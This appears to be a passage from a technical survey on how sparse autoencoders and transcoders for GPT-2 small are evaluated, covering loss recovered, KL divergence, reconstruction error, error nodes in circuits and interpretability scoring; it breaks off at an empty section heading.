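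Work on GPT-2 small uses both zero ablation and mean ablation as baselines. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that dictionaries for the outputs of the model's attention layers often recover more than 80% of the loss relative to zero ablation, with fewer than 20 features active on average. This score can't be compared with one for an MLP layer measured against mean ablation.

A harsh baseline can make a substitute look better than it is. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) studied a version of Pythia-410M adapted to predict cell types. Replacing all of its MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the layers raised it to 12.67. By the formula above, the transcoders recovered 79% of the loss, even though the loss with them was nearly double the original.

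But a rise of 2.15 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of what it was. The baseline, the model without MLP layers, also did worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of about 10.8 over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. With a baseline loss of 6, the same transcoders would have recovered only 39%. Reporting the three losses is safer than reporting the percentage alone.

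### Comparing whole predictions

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. A substitute can change the rest of the prediction without affecting it. Suppose there are three possible next tokens and the correct one is "cat":

| Next token | Intact model | With substitute A | With substitute B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
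| horse | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Substitute A raises the loss by 0.22 nats. Substitute B leaves the loss unchanged, even though it makes "horse" nine times as likely as "dog" where the original model gave "dog" the higher probability.

KL divergence takes in all the probabilities. If p is the intact model's probability for a token and q is the altered model's, then

KL = Σ p ln(p / q), summed over every possible next token.

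This gives about 0.10 for A and 0.38 for B, so B has changed the prediction more. KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so every change adds to the average over many tokens. Changes in loss can be negative, because a substitute sometimes happens to raise the probability of the correct token, and averaging lets these improvements cancel out harmful changes on other tokens.

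Some researchers also report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the altered model's most likely token matches the original's. It would count A as a failure and B as a success, whereas KL divergence ranks A above B. Top-1 accuracy is easy to understand but doesn't measure how far the other probabilities have moved.

KL divergence is the most direct of these measures for checking whether a substitute behaves like the original model. However, loss is more commonly used for GPT-2 small's MLP dictionaries, including in the main comparison of transcoders with SAEs.

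### Transcoders and SAEs on layer 8

Dunefsky and colleagues made that comparison on GPT-2 small's layer 8, the ninth layer, since numbering starts at 0. They trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs with sparsity penalties from λ = 6 × 10⁻⁵ to λ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. They swapped each of the 14 dictionaries into the model and measured the loss on the same 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText. They compared these losses with that of the intact model, as the best case, and that of the model with the layer mean-ablated, as the worst.

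Plotting loss against L0 gives one curve for each type of dictionary. These curves are easier to compare than a single pair of dictionaries, since one dictionary could have a lower loss simply because it has more active features. Across the tested range, which extends to an L0 of roughly 140, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. The researchers ran the same test on layer 15 of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and the transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size.

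On GPT-2 small, the losses of the intact and mean-ablated models differ by at most about 0.12 nats. Both fit on the graph's loss axis, which is labeled from 3.60 to 3.68 in steps of 0.02 and could extend up to one step past each end label. A difference of 0.01 nats between a transcoder and an SAE would therefore change the loss recovered by at least 8 percentage points.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 small with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In an early write-up of the project, the researchers suggested that this may have led the model to develop backup mechanisms that compensate when a layer is missing, which would explain why ablating the layer does so little harm. If so, the same mechanisms could hide a substitute's mistakes. A small rise in loss would then be weak evidence that the substitute does what the layer does, because it could also mean that the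 rest of the model works well enough without the layer on most tokens.

The researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so the comparison may favour them. However, the early write-up reports a version of the experiment with a learning rate 20 times as high, and there the two curves for layer 8 were almost the same, with transcoders slightly ahead. The finding that transcoders are no worse than SAEs on this layer therefore held at both learning rates.

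Still, the result covers only one of the 12 layers, and it shows only how much the swap raises the loss. A transcoder and an SAE with the same loss could be failing on different tokens, and Dunefsky and colleagues left a comparison of the two methods' errors to future work.

### Converting loss into compute

Loss figures are hard to interpret, partly because reducing loss by a few hundredths of a nat can take a lot of extra training. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed converting the loss of the model with the substitute in place into training compute. They find how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to that loss, then divide by the compute used to train the original. When they put their SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the resulting loss corresponded to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

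The conversion needs a curve that relates compute to loss. Such curves often follow a power law over a wide range, L = A × C^(−α), where C is the compute and A and α are constants fitted to a series of trained models. In that case

equivalent share of compute = (L_intact / L_substitute)^(1/α).

For GPT-2 small, the calculation is only illustrative because it assumes a value for α. If α = 0.05 and a single-layer transcoder raises the loss from 3.59 to 3.64, the ratio of the losses is 0.986, and raising it to the power 1/α = 20 gives 0.76. The rise of 0.05 nats would then be equivalent to training with about a quarter less compute. With α = 0.07, the reduction would be 18%. A proper estimate would need models of several sizes, trained on GPT-2's data and tested on the same passages as the substitute.

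*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* presents SAEs with about 25,000 features and an L0 between 5 and 70. Replacing the residual stream with their reconstructions gives a loss between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on the layer, compared with about 3.3 for the intact model. The largest increase, about 0.3 nats, is roughly the difference in loss on the Pile between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which was trained on the same amount of text with about seven times as much compute.

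Replacing the residual stream is a harder test than replacing one MLP layer, because the stream also carries the output of every earlier layer. An SAE on an MLP layer's output can only damage what that layer adds.

The compute figure measures the average damage from the swap, but the damaged model may not otherwise resemble one trained with less compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is worse at nearly everything, whereas a model with the substitute might fail badly on rare tokens and match the original elsewhere.

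### Replacing all 12 layers

Testing a full account of the MLP layers requires replacing all of them together. The attention heads stay as they are, but every MLP output comes from a dictionary. This is a much harder test than replacing a single layer because the earlier dictionaries alter the input to each later one.

Let x be the input that a layer receives in the original model, and let e be the change in that input caused by substitutions in earlier layers. The transcoder's output then differs from the correct output by

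TC(x + e) − MLP(x) = [TC(x + e) − MLP(x + e)] + [MLP(x + e) − MLP(x)].

The first bracket is the transcoder's own error on the altered input. It may be larger than usual because the transcoder was trained only on inputs from the original model. The second bracket would remain even if the transcoder were perfect, because the original layer would also respond differently to an altered input. Both errors enter the residual stream, which later layers take as input, and attention heads can copy them to later tokens. An altered attention pattern can also bring in information from the wrong token.

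How quickly the total error grows depends on whether later layers amplify or shrink the error they receive. Suppose each of the 12 layers adds one unit of error, and the error already present grows by 10% per layer. The final error is then 21.4 units instead of 12. If the existing error shrinks by 10% per layer, the final error is only 7.2 units. Real errors are vectors, so they can also partly cancel.

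In the early write-up of the transcoder project, replacing all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats on a subset of OpenWebText. This 0.64-nat increase means the typical probability of the correct token fell by almost half. If loss is proportional to compute^(−α), the altered model would be equivalent to one trained with about 4% of the original compute for α = 0.05, or about 10% for α = 0.07.

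Layers 0 and 11 had the least accurate transcoders. When the researchers put the original MLPs back in those two layers, the loss fell to 4.06, so the two transcoders accounted for more than a quarter of the rise. For layer 0, the researchers suggested that GPT-2 small uses the MLP to extend its token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. If the layer does produce something specific to each token, its output would be hard to reproduce with a sparse dictionary, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, about twice as many as the transcoder has features.

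The researchers considered 4.23 a decent result. It is far from a collapse, but a model that has lost this much accuracy can't replace GPT-2 small in general. The figure also doesn't show how much the errors compound, because 12 separate rises of 0.053 nats would add up to the same 0.64. Testing this would require replacing each layer alone, adding up the 12 rises and comparing the sum with the rise from replacing all 12 together.

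Cross-layer transcoders can also make the full replacement. Goodfire reports 59% token accuracy for its version on GPT-2 small and describes this as consistent with the results in *Circuit Tracing*. That paper measured how often an 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same after the replacement. With Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder, which had 10 million features, it stayed the same in 50% of cases. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on this measure than separate transcoders for each layer.

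The researchers measured the 50% match rate only on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed the easiest cases, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. The difference between 59% and 50% is therefore no reason to think that GPT-2 small is easier to replace, especially if the two tests selected text differently. Neither percentage can be converted into a loss, so they don't show whether cross-layer transcoders damage GPT-2 small less than the 12 separate transcoders did.

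Partly because the full replacement is this inaccurate, researchers who trace how features affect each other usually work with a local replacement model. They build it for one prompt by recording the dictionary's error at each layer and token and adding it back as a fixed vector. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

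The outputs here match exactly however poor the dictionary is, so the match can't be used to measure fidelity. *Circuit Tracing* instead estimates how much of the influence on the output passes through features and how much comes from the added errors. Its replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens rather than to an error. Its completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for each step in which features or tokens supply most of the input. On one prompt, separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 for completeness but 0.37 for replacement, while the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 and 0.61.

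*CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* classifies the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the model keeps 80% of its performance when dictionaries replace its MLP layers.

They also added corrections to their replacement models and trained the corrections on a combination of each layer's FVU and the KL divergence from the original model. The models they tested use gated MLPs, unlike GPT-2 small, but the same kind of training could be used on GPT-2 small. It would penalise errors according to their effect on the final prediction, including errors that build up across layers. However, one layer's substitute could learn to compensate for another's mistakes, which would lower the KL divergence while making the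 individual layers less faithful to the originals. Each layer's FVU would therefore still be worth reporting alongside the KL divergence.

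## Finding out what the reconstruction error contains

If a transcoder has an FVU of 0.2, a fifth of the variance in the layer's output is missing. The missing part could be noise that doesn't affect the rest of GPT-2 small, or it could come from computation that no feature describes. The size of the error doesn't show which it is, so researchers have compared the error with random vectors, tried to predict it from the model's activations and traced its effects through circuits.

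Most of these experiments used SAEs on the residual stream, so their results do not automatically apply to MLP layers.

### Comparing the error with random errors

In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (March 2024), Wes Gurnee tested the residual-stream SAEs from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. For each activation, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction. If the SAE's error were like random noise, replacing the activation with either the reconstruction or the random point should change the model's predictions by about the same amount.

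The experiment covered 2 million tokens in passages of 128, with substitutions at one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, the KL divergence with the SAE's reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as with the random point. The rise in loss showed a similar gap. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens do not explain the difference.

Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but Gurnee found that this shrinkage did not explain the gap. Another possibility was that SAE errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated and add up, while random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position in each of 16,000 passages. At that position, the KL divergence from the SAE error was still more than twice that from the random error. The same held at the next position in every layer except the last.

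Gurnee compared the SAE error with 500 random errors for each of several layer-6 activations. Many SAE errors did about as much damage as the random ones, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between SAE and random damage in one layer tended to have a large gap in other layers too. Rare tokens were no more likely than common ones to have a large gap.

The random errors may have been an unfair comparison, as Gurnee acknowledged. They are equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If later layers responded to only 50 of the residual stream's 768 directions, a random error would have, on average, 50/768 of its squared length, or 6.5%, in those directions. An SAE error of the same length with half of its squared length there could cause nearly eight times as much KL divergence, which grows roughly with squared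 length for small errors.

A commenter on the post proposed an explanation more favourable to SAEs. Later layers may read the activation along particular directions and be insensitive to small changes along each one. A random error is almost perpendicular to all of those directions, so it would have little effect. If an SAE finds the right directions but gets a feature's strength wrong, its error lies along a few of them and would be large enough there to affect later layers. Gurnee replied that SAE errors should then nearly always be worse than random ones, which did not fit the variation between tokens.

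Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic random errors. They drew two artificial activations from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones and used the difference between them as the direction of the error. In a second version, they subtracted one real activation from another, both unrelated to the one they were changing. Earlier work had moved the current activation towards another one, which partly erases the original and has a large effect of its own.

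With either new baseline, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's. In layer 6 the two divergences were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but the match varied considerably between layers. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from using random directions for the baseline. SAE errors still matter, because they are about as damaging as ordinary differences of the same size between activations, and so lie largely in directions that the model uses.

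Another experiment suggests that a list of active features leaves out something about real activations. Changing a real GPT-2 activation has little effect until the change reaches a certain size, so each activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, matching some statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These resembled real activations more than simple random mixtures of features did, but they lacked the plateaus.

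The best evidence about MLP layers comes from Gurnee's repetition of the experiment on SAEs for GPT-2 small's attention layers. The KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as high with the SAE reconstructions as with random errors of the same size. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because these SAEs replace one layer's contribution rather than the whole residual stream, and the same reasoning applies to an MLP layer. Another commenter tried a related comparison on the MLP and attention outputs of layers 0 and 1, and found that layer 0's attention output was unusually sensitive to random changes. Two layers are too few to establish how the MLP dictionaries behave across the model.

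Repeating the experiment on neuron activations would need care. An MLP layer's output weights discard at least three quarters of the directions in which those activations can vary, so most of a random error would not reach the residual stream. An SAE's error could look much worse than random only because more of it reaches the residual stream.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Some errors are easy to predict from the activation x. Suppose a direction d is perpendicular to every feature direction in a dictionary. Every reconstruction then leaves out the part of x along d. The error is (d · x)d, which a fixed matrix can compute from x.

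A feature with a threshold produces an error that is not proportional to the input strength. For example, a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1 outputs 0 for an input strength of 0.5 but reproduces a strength of 2 correctly, so the errors are 0.5 and 0.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) divided SAE errors into a linear and a nonlinear part. They fitted the matrix that best predicted the error vector from the activation, and called its prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. They studied residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the matrix on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000.

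The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A similar method predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Shrinkage would have made the predicted error point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so shrinkage was at most part of the explanation.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. For example, if a dictionary has an FVU of 0.20, with 0.10 from each kind of error, a wider one might have an FVU of 0.16, with 0.06 from linear error and 0.10 from nonlinear error. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although there were too few dictionaries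 to be sure.

This would help explain why Gao and colleagues found that SAE error levels off above zero as width increases. Wider dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, so a researcher could use a small dictionary to find tokens that a large one is likely to reconstruct poorly.

Engels and colleagues suggest that features the dictionary has not yet learned are mostly in the linear error. To test this, they took a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about the same size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of its target's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the SAE trained on nonlinear error, and its features scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. These differences support the hypothesis but are fairly small.

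Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, even though it is harder to describe with features.

Engels and colleagues found that a better encoder did little to reduce the reconstruction error. They kept the decoder vectors but chose the active features and their strengths with gradient pursuit, a slower search. This lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Using SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20 worked somewhat better, predicting between 6% and 10% of the total error. Some of what one dictionary misses may therefore be present in the features of another.

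Training can also leave a feature in the error permanently, if representing it would raise the L1 penalty by more than it lowers the reconstruction error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions under which a dictionary is stable despite the error it leaves. One result is that a feature can remain in the error if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's existing features is off. Training longer with the same penalty might not recover such a feature.

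The same division would work for a transcoder, with MLP(x) − TC(x) as the error and x as the input to the matrix. A skip transcoder, like the one Paulo and colleagues proposed, should have almost no linear error. If a matrix could predict some of the remaining error from x, training could add that matrix to W_skip and reduce the loss. Dunefsky and colleagues' GPT-2 small transcoders have no skip connection, so they may have a substantial linear error. Its size can't be inferred from the residual-stream results, since a transcoder's input and output are different vectors. One linear regression per layer would measure it.

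### Carrying the error through a circuit

A circuit is a set of model components that together produce some behaviour, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with the subject. Researchers who build circuits from features would be studying a damaged model if they dropped the reconstruction error, so they usually treat it as a separate component, called an error node.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers and on its residual stream, and wrote each activation as

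x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + ε(x).

Adding an error term, ε(x), makes the usual decomposition into feature strengths and directions exact. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The researchers then estimated how much each feature and error term affected the choice of verb, and kept those with the largest effects.

To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. Faithfulness is the share of the preference that survives:

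faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty).

The value m is the average preference with only the circuit, with nothing or with the full model intact. A made-up example shows how an error node can affect the score:

| Components left intact | Preference for the correct verb | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Five features and one error node | 3.6 | 0.9 |
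| The five features only | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The six-node circuit scores 0.9, but its five features preserve only 30% of the preference without the error node. Correctly labelling all five features would therefore not be enough to explain the preference, however plausible the resulting story. The error node might itself detect whether the subject is singular or plural, or it might carry a signal that the features need in order to work.

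Counting a circuit's nodes can understate its reliance on reconstruction error, because a feature node holds one number while an error node in GPT-2 small's residual stream would hold 768. Marks and colleagues therefore did not consider error nodes fairly comparable with neurons, and also tested their circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing the errors for MLP and attention outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of estimating each node's effect.

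*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the interpretable part of circuits with error nodes depends on an uninterpreted remainder. The evidence is strongest for the residual stream. Removing MLP errors had a milder effect in Pythia-70M, which suggests that an account of GPT-2 small's MLP layers might depend less on error nodes, but Pythia-70M is a smaller model and the test involved only subject-verb agreement. Including error nodes also affects comparisons between features and neurons. In tests on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues allowed SAE circuits to include an error term whenever its estimated effect was large enough.

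Error nodes are even more limiting when the aim is to trace a result back to its causes. In the graphs that *Circuit Tracing* draws for individual prompts, error nodes affect later features and the output, but unlike feature nodes, they have no inputs from earlier nodes, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

In one example, a user wrote to Claude 3.5 Haiku in scrambled capital and lower-case letters, asking it to write malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed features related to refusal becoming active at the start of the reply, but it could not show what in the request had activated them. The dictionary probably failed on these words because the text was so unlike its training data.

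*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the errors in a local replacement model are specific to one prompt. They can therefore be wrong after an intervention. Suppose a layer computes x² and its transcoder computes 1.5x. On a prompt where x is 2, the layer outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the error node adds the missing 1. If an experiment then lowers x to 1, the real layer outputs 1, but the replacement outputs 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 because the error node stays fixed at 1.

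A graph can match the model's output but mispredict an intervention, partly because its errors are held fixed. Frozen attention patterns and normalisation factors can also contribute. *Circuit Tracing* compared the effects of the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

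The completeness and replacement scores from such graphs show how much can depend on errors even when they make up a small share of each node's input. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tested several kinds of transcoder on the same 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, transcoders for separate layers had an average completeness of 0.89 but a replacement score of 0.58. The paper's cross-layer design scored 0.90 and 0.62. If 10% of the influence at each step comes from errors, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along five-step paths avoids error nodes.

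*CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2's MLP layers, which means that about a fifth of the influence on the output passes through error nodes. The score does not show what the errors represent.

### Training on the model's predictions

If some errors matter more than others, training could give priority to the ones that affect the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs in this way on GPT-2 small's residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10. They called an ordinary SAE local, because its loss depends only on the activation it reconstructs. An end-to-end SAE instead passes its output through the rest of the model, and its loss is

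L = KL divergence from the original predictions + L1 penalty.

The model's own weights stay fixed. The end-to-end loss does not penalize errors in reconstructing the activation, so the SAE can leave out anything that has no effect on the predictions. The SAE could also produce the right predictions by making later layers compute them differently. A third version discourages this by also penalizing errors in later layers' activations.

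All the SAEs began with 46,080 features and trained on about 410 million tokens. The comparison before layer 6 used three that raised GPT-2 small's loss by similar amounts:

| SAE | L0 | Features in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later-layer penalty | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both kinds of end-to-end SAE needed at most about half as many active features as the local one. At equal L0, they raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the local one did. Giving the local SAEs more features or twice as much training text did not noticeably close the gap. The version with the later-layer penalty showed no loss of interpretability under automated scoring.

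Braun and colleagues found a direction in the activations before layer 10 that helps explain the advantage. The activations varied most along this direction, mainly because of extreme values at the first position in a passage. The local SAE reproduced it faithfully and had 593 features in a cluster that pointed partly away from it. The SAE with the later-layer penalty had only two features in that cluster and reproduced the direction poorly after the first position. But this large reconstruction error was almost harmless. When the researchers replaced the activation's value along the direction with one from another passage, leaving the first position unchanged, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions they tested.

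The plain end-to-end SAE gave better predictions than the local SAE, but its activations differed much more from the original model's at every later layer, which suggests that it reached similar predictions by a different route. Its reconstructions of the activations entering layer 6 averaged only 31% of the original length, excluding the first position, against 92% for the local SAE. Layer normalisation hides some of this shrinkage by rescaling the activations before later layers use them. Training the end-to-end SAE twice from different random starting points also produced quite different sets of features, which means that many dictionaries can preserve the predictions about equally well.

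The later-layer penalty solved much of this problem. With it, two training runs found similar features, and errors in the later layers were close to the local SAE's. Training either kind of end-to-end SAE still took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local one. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) argues that a short final stage of end-to-end training is enough. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M trained on reconstruction error alone for 95% of their 500 million tokens, then on reconstruction error plus KL divergence for the rest.

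Lee and Heimersheim also examined Braun and colleagues' layer-6 SAEs by moving activations further and further in the direction of each SAE's error. With the end-to-end SAEs, the model's predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations were about 82 apart on average. This fits the idea that end-to-end training pushes errors into directions that have little effect on the model's predictions, at least up to a certain distance.

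Moving activations along the end-to-end SAEs' feature directions did not affect the model's predictions more than moving them along a local SAE's. This was surprising because end-to-end training had selected the features for their importance. Lee and Heimersheim suggested that end-to-end features may be spread more evenly across all directions, including ones the model hardly uses. They also warned that comparing the SAEs at equal L0 might be unfair.

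Later work gives more examples of larger reconstruction errors changing the predictions less. *ReSAE* (2026) first removes the part of each activation that is linearly predictable from an earlier layer and trains the SAE on what remains. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the predictions better when several layers were replaced together. In models with gated MLPs, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that transcoders had FVUs between those of two substitutes made from the layers' own neurons but changed the predictions substantially more than either.

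A dictionary can improve predictions without being more faithful to the model. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), replacing activations with their reconstructions lowered the loss below that of the original model. The reconstruction error was largely perpendicular to the direction in which a small change would most affect the loss. Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33. This part was therefore making the original model's predictions worse, so an explanation of that model's behavior has to include it.

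Braun and colleagues left sites other than the residual stream to future work. The same training could be used for a transcoder on one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers. For layer 8, though, the training signal could be weak, because ablating that layer barely harms the model's predictions. The transcoder would still need a penalty for errors in reconstructing the MLP output, so that it reproduces what the layer does.

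## Scoring features and neurons for interpretability

Researchers measure how understandable a feature or neuron is in two main ways. A person can study the text that activates it and rate how well a single explanation fits. Or a language model can write a short description, and researchers can test how well a second model uses it to predict the feature or neuron's activity.

Features have usually scored much higher than neurons by both methods. However, the main comparisons used other models, so they did not compare GPT-2 small's MLP neurons with features from the same layer.

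### Rating by hand

Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team rate features and neurons from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from each one. The rater looked at this text and at the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next, proposed an explanation, and gave points for four things:

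| Judgement | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the explanation | 0 to 3 |
| How well the most active tokens fit it | 0 to 5 |
| How well the likely next tokens fit it | 0 to 3 |
| How specific the explanation is | 0 to 3 |

The maximum total is 14. When some of the next tokens did not fit, the rater could add one point if the unit's effect on them was clearly smaller than on the tokens that fit.

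The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score for features was 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not suggest any explanation for it.

Sampling from the whole range of activations makes the test harder to pass. A neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one if all the examples come from its strongest activations, because the others may activate it more weakly. Features also matched their explanations less well at low activations, but they still did far better than neurons.

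The result depends on one rater, who was an author of the paper. The rubric also suits a one-layer model, where the MLP's output goes straight to the prediction. In GPT-2 small, this is true only of the last layer. A feature in layer 3 has much of its effect through later layers, so the tokens it directly makes more likely would be weaker evidence of its meaning.

### Predicting activations from a description

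Rating hundreds of thousands of units by hand is too slow, so OpenAI automated the process for its 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. An explainer model receives passages in which a neuron is highly active, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of the neuron. A simulator model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts the activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for a useless description.

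Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on years and 3 on place names. Here are its activations on two short passages, with the predictions that a simulator might make from two different descriptions:

| Token | Actual | Predicted from "years" | Predicted from "place names" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leeds | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
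| Trains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leeds | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| late | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a is the actual activation, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

The correlation is 84 / √(92.4 × 90) = 0.92 for "years" and 28 / √(92.4 × 160) = 0.23 for "place names". The neuron is active on three tokens, and "years" covers only one of them while "place names" covers the other two. "Years" still scores four times as high because its token has the largest activation, which has the most influence on the correlation.

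The score also depends on the choice of passages. On the second passage alone, a simulator given the description "years" would predict zero for every token, which makes the correlation undefined. Bricken and colleagues count such cases as zero, so the same description of the same neuron can score 0.92 or 0.

Strong activations are rare in random text, so researchers usually score features and neurons on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took a 64-token passage from each of 50,000 lines of OpenWebText and found the 20 that activated each unit most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a description of the unit from five of these. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict activations on five others and five random passages, so each score came from only 640 tokens.

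Most of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored badly on this kind of measure. OpenAI found just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, or about 0.3% of the total. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The OpenAI researchers also searched that layer for directions whose activations were easy to predict from a description, and these averaged 0.718. This suggests that some directions in the layer are easier to describe than its neurons. However, the search optimised the score itself, so the result does not show that the model uses those directions.

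These figures may understate the scores for GPT-2 small, which is much smaller, since Atkinson and Feucht note that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew.

A high score can also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL descriptions by checking whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its description and on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the activations of the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

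### Detection and fuzzing

Features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so knowing when one fires matters more than knowing how strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced predicting strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model receives a description and a passage and decides whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether every marked token fits the description. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on either test.

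The neuron from the earlier example shows how the tests differ. This time there are also two passages in which it does not fire, and the description is "years":

| Passage | Neuron fires? | Detection answer | Marked tokens | Fuzzing answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She left Leeds in 1974 | Yes | Yes (right) | Leeds, 1974 | No (wrong) |
| Trains from Leeds run late | Yes | No (wrong) | Leeds | No (wrong) |
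| The soup needs more salt | No | No (right) | soup | No (right) |
| My brother plays the cello | No | No (right) | plays | No (right) |

The description that had a simulation score of 0.92 has a detection score of 75% and a fuzzing score of 50%, which is no better than guessing. In real tests, the researchers used 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that did not. They took the activating passages equally from ten levels of activation strength, so a description could not score well by covering only the strongest activations.

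People rated 81 descriptions against at least five passages each, and their ratings agreed best with fuzzing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores can also differ widely for a single feature. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, which fires on parts of web addresses that contain search terms, scored 0.97 for fuzzing but 0.19 for simulation. A marked web address is easy to tell from other marked text, but predicting which parts of the address will activate the feature is hard.

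### Features compared with neurons

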